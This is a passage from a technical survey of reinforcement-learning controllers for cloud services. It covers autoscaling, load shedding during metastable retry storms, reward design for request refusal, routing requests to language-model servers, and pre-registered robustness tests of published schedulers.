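RLScale-Bench gives its agents accurate, current readings, so it leaves out observation lag, the one condition in which Rossi and colleagues' agent kept a small lead over a controller equivalent to HPA. In *Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers* (2025), Asadi, Ali and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich ran two PPO autoscalers on real and synthetic workloads under less favourable conditions. They found that the policies became unstable and their performance declined, which they attribute to three conditions that break the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning.

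The first is drift, in the system as well as the workload. Suppose a software update makes each request use 50% more CPU time. In RLScale-Bench's formula, CPU use on two replicas sharing 160 requests a minute would rise from 61% to 89%. HPA would add a third replica, because it responds to CPU use whatever the cause. An agent that had learned to run two replicas at that request rate might not add one, especially if CPU use was never high at that rate during training.

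Asadi and colleagues also found that the orchestrator, the software that starts, stops and places containers, can obscure the effects of the agent's actions. For example, Kubernetes might restart a container just after the agent adds a replica. The restart raises latency, but the reward function penalises the agent for adding the replica. If this happens often, the agent learns that adding replicas is harmful.

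Late or unreliable measurements have a similar effect. If latency readings are 30 seconds old and the agent acts every 15 seconds, it is still penalised for the old overload after it correctly adds replicas. The good readings arrive two steps later, and if the agent has just removed a replica, it is rewarded for the removal. The agent can in principle learn to connect an action with a reward two steps later, but this is harder if the delay varies.

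Asadi and colleagues argue that together these conditions make autoscaling a partially observable problem, in which the readings do not fully determine the state of the system. Suppose four replicas run at 90% CPU and the service needs six. The agent should add two if it has not yet reacted, but wait if it requested two a few seconds ago and they are still starting. When the readings include only running replicas, both situations look the same, so a policy that uses only the current readings must treat them alike. It will either respond too slowly or keep requesting replicas until the first ones start.

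A designer can reduce the ambiguity by adding recent actions, the number of replicas still starting and the age of each reading to the agent's inputs. A network with memory could infer some of this from past readings. Asadi and colleagues call for designs that model these hidden conditions, since a better learning algorithm alone does not supply the missing information. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) lists delayed monitoring and warm-up time among the obstacles for learned autoscalers. It gives them as one reason why training in advance, limits on the agent's actions and human oversight remain important.

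Testing on a real cluster would expose an agent to these delays without anyone having to model them. *ScaleBench* (2026) presents a platform for such tests that runs each autoscaler as a native part of Kubernetes. Researchers can also use it to assess how hard a controller is to install and integrate, which simulator comparisons of cost and violations leave out.

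## Refusing requests under overload

An autoscaler cannot help immediately when traffic surges. *TopFull* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites start-up times of 41 to 124 seconds for a new virtual machine on two large commercial clouds. Until the new capacity arrives, the service has to refuse some requests. The controller has to decide quickly how many to refuse and of which kind, because an overload can continue after its cause has gone.

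### How retries prolong an overload

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) introduced a common framework for such overloads. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and the system's reaction keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) classifies 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade as metastable failures. Often, the reaction is that clients that have waited too long send their requests again. According to *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), these retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures that Huang and colleagues collected.

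Huang and colleagues describe a service that can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600, and retries then double the load to 1,400. Suppose the interference lasts ten seconds, and each client gives up after one second and resends its request once. The server processes queued requests in order of arrival, including those whose clients have given up.

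| Period | New requests per second | Retries per second | Capacity per second | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 s | 700 | 0 | 600 | 700 |
| 7 to 10 s | 700 | 700 | 600 | 3,100 |
| 10 to 70 s | 700 | 700 | 1,000 | 27,100 |

After six seconds the queue holds 600 requests, so a new request waits one second, and the first retries arrive a second later. A minute after the interference ends, a new request waits 27 seconds. By then the server is answering 1,000 requests a second, but every answer comes too late. If the interference had lasted five seconds, the queue would have reached only 500 requests and cleared in less than two seconds.

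An overload can sustain itself when λ(1 + R) is greater than μ, where λ is the arrival rate, μ is the service rate and R is the maximum number of retries per request. This service is therefore vulnerable above 500 requests a second with one retry, and above 250 with three.

One remedy is to cap retries at a share of all requests, as Google's guidance for operators recommends. With a cap of 10%, the load would be at most 770 requests per second, and the queue of 27,100 would clear in about two minutes. Discarding the whole queue would work faster, and nothing would be lost because the server would have answered all of those requests too late. Clients that had sent a request in the last second would still retry, but they would add a queue of only 400, which would clear in 0.4 seconds, too soon to trigger further retries.

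A simulator that replays a fixed trace cannot produce this failure, because its arrivals do not respond to delays.

Metastable failures can also occur without retries. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes on a language-model server used by software agents. These agents resend a growing conversation with every call, and the server saves time by caching its earlier work on it. In the hour after the surge, 17 sessions met their targets, compared with 138 without the surge. Slower answers had kept sessions open for longer, the open sessions had overfilled the cache, and the server had to redo the lost work. In a second experiment, ending all the sessions from a burst restored service within two minutes. Before the surge, the server was processing prompts at a twelfth of its maximum rate, and Lu and colleagues note that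 neither utilisation nor queue length gave much warning. A reinforcement learning agent that observed only those two measures would have had little reason to refuse requests.

Refusing a few sessions early may be enough to handle a surge. Lu and colleagues designed a controller that admits sessions according to the cache space they are likely to need. In simulated three- to sixfold surges, it refused at most 2.2% of sessions and completed at least 95%.

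Once such a failure has begun, its cause is hard to identify. *SREGym* (2026) tested AI agents that diagnose and repair faulty services. None worked out how the trigger and a shortage of resources had combined to cause a metastable failure. One blamed a nonexistent network delay and never restarted the programs, although a restart would have ended the failure.

### Rewards that favour refusing everyone or no one

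The penalty used to train Decima and the Park load balancer, one point per second for each job in the system, would not work for load shedding. It favours fast completion only because those agents cannot change the arrival rate. An agent that can refuse jobs can bring the penalty to zero by refusing everything.

Other simple rewards have similar faults. Suppose 1,500 requests a second reach a server that can answer 1,000, and the SLO is 50 ms. If the server admits *a* requests a second, the mean response time in the textbook single-server queue is 1/(1,000 − *a*) seconds, and the share of requests that take longer than 50 ms is e^(−0.05(1,000 − *a*)). Goodput is the number of requests the server answers within the SLO each second.

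| Requests admitted per second | Mean response time | Goodput per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 ms | 10 |
| 920 | 12.5 ms | 903 |
| 990 | 100 ms | 390 |
| 1,500 | Grows without limit | Falls to 0 |

An agent rewarded only for the speed of accepted requests does best by refusing nearly all requests, as in the first row. An agent rewarded only for the number it accepts never refuses any. Goodput is highest at about 920 requests a second, so rewarding it avoids both extremes. These conclusions come from the formulas, not from observations of agents.

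A weighted-sum reward can have the same problem. *Multi-Objective Adaptive Rate Limiting in Microservices Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to raise or lower a service's request limit. The reward gives a weight of 0.5 to the fraction of requests that succeed, 0.4 to latency, and 0.1 to keeping the limit steady. The latency score is 1 whenever responses meet their target.

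The formula does not specify whether the total includes refused requests. If the total includes them, admitting 920 of the 1,500 requests in the example earns about 0.71 and admitting 10 earns 0.40, so the agent has an incentive to admit more requests. If the total includes only admitted requests, both limits earn 0.9, and the agent has no incentive to admit more than 10 requests a second.

Lyu and colleagues report large gains over fixed limits, but their figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 23.7% more throughput and 31.4% lower 99th-percentile latency, while the conclusion gives 30.9% and 38.2%. The 99th-percentile latency met the 500 ms target on periodic traffic (410 ms) but exceeded it on bursts (710 ms) and mixed traffic (550 ms). They also report a 90-day deployment that handled 500 million requests a day and had 82% fewer incidents of degraded service, but they do not state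 the baseline for that reduction. The deployment would be an exception to the finding by Khilji and colleagues that operators do not use learned orchestration at scale, but the claim needs more detail to be strong evidence.

### Which requests goodput sacrifices

Goodput counts every request equally, so an agent that maximises it first refuses the requests that take longest to process. Suppose a server has one second of processing time to handle 800 account look-ups, which take 1 ms each, and 100 purchases, which take 10 ms each. If we ignore queues, goodput is highest when the server answers all the look-ups and only 20 of the purchases. The operator might well prefer to serve the purchases first, since they bring in the money.

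*Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) compares policies for choosing which requests to refuse when requests to a language model vary greatly in length. The policy that put the burden on the longest requests never refused a short one and had the highest useful goodput in one of the two workloads tested, a balanced mix under high load. A milder policy that treated all lengths alike refused no requests but delayed many, and its useful goodput collapsed. A policy with no refusals can therefore appear gentle even when most users get their answers too late.

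Goodput also counts an answer that is a millisecond late the same as one that never arrives. This helps during a retry storm, because the agent loses no reward by discarding requests that are already late. But the agent also gets no reward for finishing a long report after the deadline, even if the user would gladly wait for it.

### Learning to refuse from logs

An agent that learns load shedding on a live service has to be exposed to overloads, and queues can grow without bound while it explores. Li, Zha and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a policy entirely from existing logs. They argue that overloaded systems are hard to simulate accurately and that it is difficult to collect data on enough different situations with an online agent.

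Offline reinforcement learning generally uses records of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. With the next state, the method can estimate how refusing requests now will shorten the queue later. Lecuyer and colleagues computed scores for load balancers without accounting for such effects, so the scores were biased.

Li and colleagues deployed their policy on a Java service whose requests varied in running time. They report that it reacted faster than the alternatives, outperformed both rule-based controllers and supervised learning, and reached the Pareto front between throughput and tail latency. Reporting these two measures separately lets an operator see how much of the reduction in latency came from refusing requests.

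Logs from quiet periods contain little evidence about how to end an overload. Many offline methods are deliberately pessimistic, meaning they give low estimates to actions with little data behind them. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data* (Li et al., 2023) shows that pessimism gives the agent an incentive to stay within the situations that the data cover. This is usually sensible, but it could be harmful in a retry storm. Suppose the logged service never refused more than 5% of its requests. In the earlier example, refusing 5% of the 1,400 requests a second would leave 1,330, and the queue would keep growing. The server has to refuse more than 29% before the queue can shrink, and the log has no example of that.

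An operator could fill the gap by overloading a test copy of the service and randomly varying the share of requests it refuses. The test clients would have to resend late requests, as real clients do, or the logs would make a modest refusal rate look sufficient.

### TopFull's limits at each entry point

Microservices can also waste work when they refuse requests independently. If two services on a request's path each refuse half of their requests, only a quarter get through both, and the first service has already worked on the requests that the second refuses. *Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices* (2018) describes DAGOR, a rule-based controller that WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, deployed across all its microservices. DAGOR reduces this waste by giving each request a priority that all its calls inherit, so that overloaded services tend to refuse the same requests.

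DAGOR can still waste work, because a service admits requests without information about which ones another service will refuse later. Park and colleagues give an example with two types of request, each arriving 10,000 times a second. Both need service A, which can handle 10,000 requests a second, and the first type also needs service B, which can handle 3,000. If A admits 5,000 of each, B refuses 2,000 of the first type after A has worked on them, so the total goodput is 8,000. Admitting 3,000 of the first type and 7,000 of the second would raise it to 10,000.

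TopFull limits how many requests of each type can enter the application. When a service is overloaded, TopFull lowers the limits of the types that use it. It raises a type's limit again only if none of the services that type uses are overloaded. It also groups types that share overloaded services and adjusts the groups in parallel. If the operator ranks the types by importance, a fixed rule, rather than the agent, determines that the least important types have their limits lowered first.

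The agent decides only how far to move the limits. Every second, it observes goodput as a share of the current limit, along with the highest tail latency in the group, and changes the limit by anything from −50% to +50%. Its reward is

r = ΔG − ρ · max(0, latency − SLO),

where ΔG is the change in goodput since the last step and ρ sets the weight of the latency penalty. Refusing nearly everyone lowers goodput, and admitting everyone raises latency, so neither extreme pays.

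Rewarding the change in goodput gives the agent little incentive to recover quickly. If goodput rises from 200 to 900 requests a second, the changes add up to 700 whether the recovery takes 5 seconds or 40. The faster recovery earns more only through the latency penalty or a discount on later rewards. If the reward were each second's goodput instead, and goodput stayed at 200 until it recovered, an agent that recovered in 5 seconds would earn 35 × 700 = 24,500 more points than one that took 40.

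Park and colleagues first trained the agent with PPO for 48,000 episodes in a simulator of small random call graphs, which took six hours. They then trained it for 800 episodes on a real application, which took 12 hours and cost about $97. They estimate that doing all the training on the real application would have taken 30 days and cost $5,832. The second stage raised goodput by 8–9%. Training on a different application helped about as much as training on the one used in the test, so the agent had apparently learned how real services generally behave under overload rather than the details of one application.

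On Online Boutique, a small test application, TopFull's goodput was 1.82 times DAGOR's and 2.26 times that of Breakwater, a rule-based controller designed for a single server and its clients. Part of this advantage comes from setting limits where requests enter the application. To isolate the agent's contribution, Park and colleagues replaced the agent with a rule that cuts limits by 5% when latency is too high and otherwise raises them by 1%. They also tested TopFull without grouping.

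| Application | Number of services | Goodput lost with the fixed-step rule | Goodput lost without grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique | 11 | 34.4% | 2.6% |
| Train Ticket | 41 | 18.4% | 22.5% |
| Demo based on Alibaba records | 127 | 11.1% | 18.7% |

The fixed-step rule is a weak comparison for sudden surges because it needs 14 steps to halve a limit, which the agent can do in one. For a stronger test, Park and colleagues ran TopFull with Breakwater's rule, which makes larger cuts when delays are longer, and tuned the rule's step sizes. With an autoscaler running, the agent's goodput was still 1.19 times the rule's on Online Boutique and 1.75 times on Train Ticket. The rule handled the start of the surge as well as the agent did but was slower to raise the limits when new replicas became available.

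TopFull also helped the autoscaler. When a surge hit Online Boutique, all the replicas of one service failed, and the new ones the autoscaler started kept failing until enough were available at once. Average goodput was 3.91 times as high with TopFull limiting the traffic as without it.

### Four seconds without service

A later comparison found TopFull slower than a rule-based controller. *Rajomon* (Xing, Giannoukos et al., 2025) describes a controller in which clients attach tokens to their requests and each service sets a token price that rises with its queueing delay. A service refuses requests that carry too few tokens. Replies carry the prices back to clients, which then start holding requests back.

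Xing and colleagues rebuilt TopFull and raised the traffic to a hotel-search application from 4,000 to 10,000 requests a second. With TopFull, the application was unavailable for about four seconds and then recovered slowly, while Rajomon restored goodput to 5,000 requests a second within about two seconds. At higher loads, TopFull's goodput settled at about 1,000 requests a second and Rajomon's at about 3,000.

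The two studies' latency targets explain some of the difference. Park and colleagues counted any answer within one second as good, but Xing and colleagues required one within 60 ms. TopFull's 95th-percentile latency in the hotel test was about 750 ms, so nearly all of its answers would have met the one-second target. The overload also lasted only ten seconds, which puts a controller that needs five seconds to adapt at a large disadvantage.

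The delay probably came more from slow feedback than from learning. TopFull waits for measurements of complete requests and acts once a second, whereas each service in Rajomon reacts to its own queue within milliseconds. Breakwater, which uses no learning, also took two to four seconds to respond when it ran only at the entry. A learned policy that used Rajomon's local readings might react as fast as Rajomon does.

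Xing and colleagues sent requests at a fixed average rate, so delays did not cause retries. If clients gave up after one second and resent their requests, retries could double the load during four seconds without service, before TopFull brought it under control.

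## Routing requests to language-model servers

In the load-balancing cases so far, the time needed to process a request depended on its size and on the server's speed. With a language model, it also depends on what the server has processed before. Operators run many copies of a model, each on its own graphics processor (GPU) or group of GPUs, and a router picks the copy that answers each request. A web request may take tens of milliseconds of processor time, while a model's answer can occupy an expensive GPU for tens of seconds. A bad choice can therefore waste a lot of GPU time, so it is worth the router taking a few milliseconds to avoid one.

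### Why queue length is a poor guide

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt, many tokens at a time, and produces the first token of the answer. It then generates the rest one token at a time. The GPU's computing speed limits the first phase, and the speed of its memory limits the second. Operators measure the phases separately, as time to first token (TTFT) and time per output token. The prompt's length is known when a request arrives but the answer's length is not, so the router can't determine in advance how long the request will occupy the server.

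Servers also process requests in batches, because one pass through the model can add a token to many answers at once. A larger batch produces more tokens per second in total, but each answer takes longer. A queue of three short questions is the same length as a queue of three 30,000-token documents, although the documents take far longer to process.

Stored data further complicates the choice of server. While a model reads a prompt, the server saves intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. If a later prompt starts with the same text, such as the earlier turns of a conversation, the server can reuse those results. Sending such prompts to one server therefore avoids repeating the same computation on several servers, but it can overload that server.

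Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Randomization Boosts KV Caching, Learning Balances Query Load*, write the time a request takes on a server, apart from queueing, as

cost = c_stored × h + c_new × (n − h) + o,

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, h is the number already stored on that server, c_stored and c_new are the times per stored and new token, and o is the time to write the answer.

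Suppose a server takes 0.2 ms to process each new prompt token and no time for a stored one. Requests A and B arrive at the same time, while two servers are idle. Each request has a 6,000-token prompt, and server 1 has already stored the first 5,000 tokens of A's prompt.

| Placement | TTFT for A | TTFT for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on server 1, B on server 2 | 0.2 s | 1.2 s | 1.4 s |
| A on server 2, B on server 1 | 1.2 s | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
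| Both on server 1, A first | 0.2 s | 1.4 s | 1.6 s |

The first two placements put one request on each server, so a shortest-queue rule treats them as equal, but the second causes 71% more delay. Even putting both requests on server 1 is better than the second placement.

Rules that consider both stored data and load have to trade one off against the other, and the right balance varies. *Lodestar* reports a test of such a rule on seven GPUs. With long prompts arriving at 5 requests a second, its mean time to first token was 0.70 seconds, the lowest of the four rules tested. With shorter prompts at 10 requests a second, its mean was 3.47 seconds, while a rule that picked the server with the fewest requests averaged 1.41 seconds.

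### Lodestar's reward and training

Lodestar is a learned router from researchers at the University of Illinois, ByteDance and the University of Edinburgh. Its state includes the length of the new prompt and, for each server:

- the share of the prompt that the server has probably stored
- the numbers of running and waiting requests
- the numbers of tokens in the reading and writing phases
- the share of GPU memory in use and the GPU model

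The designers left out GPU utilisation, a common measure of load, because it reads 100% whenever any program, however small, is running on the GPU.

The action is the choice of a server, and the reward is minus the request's time to first token (TTFT) in seconds. A neural network with three hidden layers of 128 units predicts this reward for each server, and the router usually picks the server with the highest prediction, such as −0.4 over −0.9. The network uses the same weights for every server and doesn't receive the server's identity, so an operator can add servers without changing the network. This also prevents a cycle in which the network learns that one server is fast, the router floods that server with requests, and the router then avoids it after the next round of training.

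Lodestar predicts only the immediate reward of each choice, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. This makes learning fast, because every request provides a complete training example as soon as its first token appears. At 12 requests a second, Lodestar learns a good policy in about five minutes, or 3,600 decisions, far fewer than Hamadanian and colleagues' agent needed.

The log-trained predictor described earlier failed once it started choosing servers, because its choices changed the conditions it had to predict. Lodestar therefore retrains on live traffic after every 1,000 requests. It uses the latest 5,000 examples and up to 5,000 older ones, selected for variety and for how badly its predictor still handles them. In a test where the traffic changed halfway through, mean TTFT was 2.39 times as high with recent examples alone as with this mix, and 1.21 times as high with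 the full history.

Lodestar's reward includes no hand-written rules, but two such rules override the network. The first, a fallback, chooses the server if the network has had too little training, fails to respond in time, or receives inputs outside the range of its training data. The second addresses a loss that the reward doesn't count. Sending a request to the server that can answer it soonest may push out stored text that many later requests would have used. When GPU memory is more than 80% full and the prompt shares a long opening with others, a fixed function of the shared text picks two servers and the network chooses between them, so similar prompts stay together. On one agent workload, removing this rule raised mean TTFT from 1.9 to 3.2 seconds and the 99th percentile from 10.5 to 18.7 seconds.

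*Performance Aware LLM Load Balancer for Mixed Workloads* describes a Microsoft router that relies more on hand-written guidance. Its reinforcement-learning agent uses a predictor of answer length and a formula for how much different kinds of requests slow each other down when they share a server. On a mix of public data sets, the router's total latency was over 11% lower than that of existing methods.

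### Results on steady and changing traffic

The main tests of *Lodestar* used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on seven A30 GPUs, with an eighth running the router's neural network. The traffic came from records of conversations and tool-using agents, and from synthetic workloads with prompts of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. The main baseline was a rule from AIBrix, an open-source system for serving language models. It picks the server that has stored most of the prompt, unless that server is overloaded or the load is too uneven across servers.

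Across all tests, including on mixed GPUs, Lodestar's mean TTFT was 29% lower than the AIBrix rule's, and its 99th-percentile TTFT was 32% lower. On identical GPUs, the reduction in the mean ranged from 2% to 53%. Nearly all answers in the artificial workloads were close to 100 tokens long, which made one part of the problem easy.

The largest gains were on a mixed cluster of seven A30s and eight older V100s, where mean time to first token fell by 20% to 77%. The researchers had turned off prompt storage on the V100s because it made them crash. The router uses its own routing history to estimate what each server has stored, so the AIBrix rule may have sent requests to V100s to reuse stored text that didn't exist. An engineer could correct that by hand, but the rule also did badly on a cluster of A30s and newer L20s, both of which stored prompts. It overloaded the A30s, which have half as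 much memory as the L20s, while Lodestar learned to send them fewer requests.

Two tests changed the traffic partway through. In the first, the average share of text that prompts had in common rose from 5% to 50% after 10,000 requests. A copy of Lodestar that stopped learning just before the change had learned mainly to balance load. After the change, its predictions were worse and its TTFT was higher. The version that kept learning began to group similar prompts on fewer servers.

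In the second test, traffic on the mixed cluster rose from 10 to 22 requests a second, and Lodestar's mean TTFT was 77% below the AIBrix rule's. The gain was larger than in either constant-rate test, but some of it may reflect how the rule handles heavy load rather than Lodestar's ability to adapt. A version trained only on data from another cluster did very badly.

Neither test replaced the language model while the router was running. In *Simple is Better*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a router that picks the server with the lowest simulated TTFT, using first a simulator tuned for the model being served and then one tuned for a different model. Tail TTFT was 76% lower and tail time per output token 80% lower with the matching simulator. If the model were replaced, Lodestar would start with predictions for the wrong model, though it would presumably recover as it retrained.

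### What time to first token leaves out

Lodestar's designers chose TTFT because users notice it and the router can measure it soon after each decision. Total time arrives much later and depends on the length of the answer, which makes it a noisier reward. But the server that starts an answer soonest may not finish it soonest. For an answer of L tokens,

total time = TTFT + (L − 1) × time per output token.

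Suppose server 1 starts responding after 0.5 seconds and generates a token every 20 ms, while server 2 starts after 1 second and generates one every 15 ms. A 50-token answer takes 1.5 seconds on server 1 and 1.7 on server 2, but a 500-token answer takes 10.5 seconds on server 1 and 8.5 on server 2. Lodestar's reward favours server 1 in both cases, even though server 2 finishes the longer answer sooner.

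The reward also leaves out the delay a new request causes for others. Suppose each extra request adds 0.5 ms to the time per token for everyone in the batch. If 30 answers in progress each have 400 tokens left, the new request delays them by 6 seconds in total. On a server with only 10 such answers, the total would be 2 seconds. Lodestar would still pick the busier server if it offered a slightly shorter TTFT. Decima's penalty of one point per second for every unfinished job would include these delays, but an agent trained on it would have to learn from effects spread over many later decisions.

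*DolphinRouting* (2026) sorts requests into groups and decides whether to send each group to a system that processes prompts and generates answers on separate servers. The reward is the share of requests that finish within a target total time. Requests with long answers are the most likely to miss a shared target, so a router might let them run late to help others finish on time, unless the operator gives them longer targets.

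The weights in a reward can also favour short requests. Sharifullin's *Adaptive Inference Batching using Policy Gradients* (2026) trained an agent in a simulator with two GPUs, where half the requests took 50 ms and half took 200 ms. The reward was throughput minus a weighted sum of latencies. With equal weights, the agent behaved much like a shortest-queue policy. When the fast requests had ten times the weight of the slow ones, it sent the fast requests to one GPU and the slow ones to the other, much as Park's load balancer reserved a server for small jobs.

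Completely separating slow requests from fast ones puts 80% of the work on one GPU, so the slow requests wait longer. The agent scored 49% higher than shortest-queue routing, but the score used the agent's reward weights, which shortest-queue routing doesn't use. Sharifullin reports average latency over all requests, which doesn't show how much longer the slow ones waited.

Lodestar's reward has no such weights, so a second of waiting counts the same for a one-line question as for a long document. The reward also doesn't penalise the router for putting a long document ahead of ten questions.

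### Learned routers and the best rules

A learned router at Google was tested against a stronger baseline than Lodestar was. Mitra, Braun and colleagues describe the router in *Predicted-Latency Based Scheduling for LLMs*. It uses decision trees instead of a neural network to predict both TTFT and time per output token from recent live traffic. They tested it on 13 servers with eight H200 GPUs each, running a 480-billion-parameter model, with traffic modelled on a week of requests to an internal Google service. One baseline was a rule that added scores for stored text, queue length and memory use, first with equal weights and then with weights tuned for this workload.

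| Router | Median total time | 95th-percentile total time | Median TTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each server in turn | 15.98 s | 38.85 s | 4.47 s |
| Rule with equal weights | 16.42 s | 35.06 s | 2.86 s |
| Rule with tuned weights | 13.42 s | 26.55 s | 3.38 s |
| Learned predictions | 9.06 s | 22.57 s | 0.97 s |

In Mitra and colleagues' figures, the learned router's median total time was 32% lower than the best rule's. They report this reduction as 43%, which is actually the reduction relative to using each server in turn. Tuning the best rule's three weights closed about two-fifths of the gap between the equal-weight rule and the learned router, so comparing the router only with the untuned rule would have exaggerated the benefit of learning, as with the threshold rule in Rossi and colleagues' simulator.

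The Google router also uses a rule to preserve stored text. For 99% of requests, it considers only servers that have stored at least 80% of the prompt, unless there are none or their predicted TTFT is more than 5 seconds worse than the best elsewhere. For the other 1%, it considers every server, which spreads copies of popular text. Even so, it performed only as well as the equal-weight rule in a test where 150 groups of five users each had their own 6,000-token instructions. Performance there depended on which instructions the servers discarded, and the latency predictions don't account for how this affects later requests. Google uses the router in production in its Vertex AI service, where it reduced TTFT by up to 40%. The router learns to predict latencies but does not learn to maximise a long-run return.

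The strongest recent rule needs no tuning. LMetric, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, gives each server the score

new tokens to read × number of requests in the batch,

and picks the lowest. The first factor includes tokens already waiting on the server. A weighted sum of the two would need a weight, but in a product, any weight multiplies every server's score equally and so doesn't affect the choice. In the example above, request A would leave server 1 with 1,000 new tokens to read and server 2 with 6,000. LMetric picks server 1 unless its batch is more than six times as large as server 2's.

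On 16 H20 GPUs with chatbot traffic, LMetric's mean TTFT was 92% lower than that of a rule that considers only load. The router that picks the lowest simulated TTFT has the same goal as Lodestar. On traffic from tool-using agents, LMetric's mean TTFT was 10% higher than that router's, but its time per output token was 30% lower, probably because LMetric's score includes the batch size.

In May 2026, Alibaba sent a third of one cluster's live traffic to servers using LMetric and the rest to servers using the company's previous rule, a weighted sum. With the same number of requests per GPU, LMetric's mean time to first token was 39% lower and its mean time per output token was 51% lower.

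LMetric can fail when too many requests share text that only a few servers have stored. If 2 of 16 servers hold the text, this can happen once those requests exceed an eighth of the traffic. Zhang and colleagues found one such case in Alibaba's production traffic, where LMetric kept overloading a few servers and did no better than balancing load alone. They added a check that temporarily excludes those servers.

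Other rules also combine reuse of stored text with load balancing. *DualMap* (2026) uses the start of the prompt to pick two candidate servers, then chooses the one with more stored text unless its load could make it miss the TTFT target. *CacheRoute* (Cheng, 2026) describes a Meta router that periodically plans which servers will handle the most common prompt openings. On 60 H100 GPUs, the router handled 2.3 times as many requests as the best of five comparators while keeping 99th-percentile TTFT within 3.5 seconds. On two other workloads, the gain shrank or disappeared because reusing stored text saved too little work to make up for the uneven load.

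A router gains little from stored text when writing the answer takes most of the time. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) reports that a rule using stored text and load handled 2.9 times as much input as one that used each server in turn when the model generated code, but about the same amount on a reasoning workload. Predicting answer lengths might help more in such cases. *Astrolabe* (Da and Kalyvianaki, 2025) estimates each answer's length, simulates the latency on two randomly chosen servers and picks the better one. Compared with rules that consider load, this reduced mean time to first token by 8–36% but mean total time by at most 5.6%, and it did not increase the number of requests the servers could handle within their targets.

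Nobody has compared Lodestar with LMetric directly. Zhang and colleagues found that a well-tuned weighted sum was faster than a simplified AIBrix rule, and LMetric did better than the weighted sum. Lodestar's average gain over a similar AIBrix rule therefore doesn't show that it would beat LMetric on identical GPUs. Learning has a clearer advantage on mixed GPUs, because LMetric's score counts a new token the same on every server. Alibaba avoids this problem by giving each cluster a single type of GPU, so a learned router would be most useful to operators who want to mix types in one pool.

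## Published schedulers under stale readings, changed workloads and attacks

A common explanation for why operators do not use learned controllers is that late readings, noisy data and unfamiliar workloads degrade them. Khilji and colleagues tested this explanation on DeepRM, Decima, and Rossi and colleagues' autoscaler, predicting that each would do worse than a rule-based comparator under each of three disturbances. Seven of the nine predictions failed, but the researchers do not conclude that the learned policies are robust. They trace several of the failed predictions to weak comparators or details of the tests.

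### Nine predictions made in advance

Khilji and colleagues tested the schedulers with old readings, a workload with more very large jobs, and small malicious changes to the agent's inputs. Before each of these tests, they recorded the comparator, the measure, the size of the disturbance, and the result that would count against the prediction. This practice, called pre-registration, stops researchers from choosing favourable settings after seeing the results.

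Each test had 30 paired runs, in which the learned policy and its comparator handled the same workload. With nine independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The researchers therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on, before comparing them with 5%.

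The table shows how far each learned policy was ahead of the strongest rule in its system's released code. For DeepRM, that rule packs jobs into the free CPU and memory, and for Decima, it divides the executors statically.

| Condition | DeepRM's lead in mean slowdown | Decima's lead in mean JCT (simulator time units) |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 24.5 | 3.0% of the comparator's JCT |
| Old readings | 195.7 | 716,396 |
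| More very large jobs | 91.8 | 8,044 |
| Malicious changes to inputs | 23.6 | 2,001 |

The count of seven failed predictions is a poor guide to how well the learned policies coped. A prediction failed whenever the learned policy stayed ahead of its comparator, even if its performance had fallen more than the comparator's. In the attack on DeepRM, for example, the packing rule received accurate readings, so the attack could harm only DeepRM. DeepRM's lead shrank from 24.5 to 23.6, but the prediction still counted as a failure. The two successful predictions were both about the autoscaler, which was already behind its comparator without any disturbance.

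### A packing rule that did nothing

Without disturbance, DeepRM had a mean slowdown of 36.5, compared with 61.0 for the packing rule. When readings were ten steps old, DeepRM's lead grew eightfold, largely because the packing rule did nothing in 68.6% of the disturbed steps.

The rule probably failed because an old reading can lead a scheduler to pick a job that has already started or no longer fits. The test software treated such a choice as doing nothing. Suppose job A started eight steps ago, but the ten-step-old reading still lists it as waiting. The rule picks job A again, and the free capacity stays idle even if job B would fit. When Khilji and colleagues changed the software to start the first waiting job that fits instead, DeepRM's lead shrank by 63%, to about 72.

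That is still three times the undisturbed lead, so DeepRM may tolerate old readings better than the packing rule does. But a real scheduler starts the jobs itself and can keep an up-to-date list of those still waiting, so only its readings from the machines would be late. A test that delayed only those readings would be a better guide to performance on a live cluster.

### Decima's missing comparison

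Khilji and colleagues could not reproduce two of Decima's published comparisons from its released code. Decima's 21% advantage over tuned fair sharing was measured on a real cluster, but the code contains only the simulator. The code's reference evaluation includes two scheduling rules, static division and first-in-first-out, but there is no runnable version of Graphene, the strongest baseline in the simulations with Alibaba's jobs.

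Their figure of 3.0% comes from a different comparator and set-up, so it does not show that the 21% was wrong. They also trained Decima for 10,000 rounds, the full length set in the released code, whereas Mao and colleagues reported at least 50,000. If the two counts measure the same thing, the retrained agent received much less training.

The static division never moves executors between jobs, so Khilji and colleagues added a rule they describe as stronger, which gives free executors to the job with the least work remaining. Decima beat this rule in all four conditions, but the rule seems to have been much slower than the static division. Under attack, Decima's mean JCT was 2,001 time units shorter than the static division's and about 150,000 shorter than the added rule's. The attack affects neither rule, so if both comparisons used the same jobs, the added rule's mean JCT was about 148,000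 units longer than the static division's.

This fits Mao and colleagues' original experiments, in which shortest job first did worse than fair sharing. Tuned fair sharing would have been a harder test for Decima.

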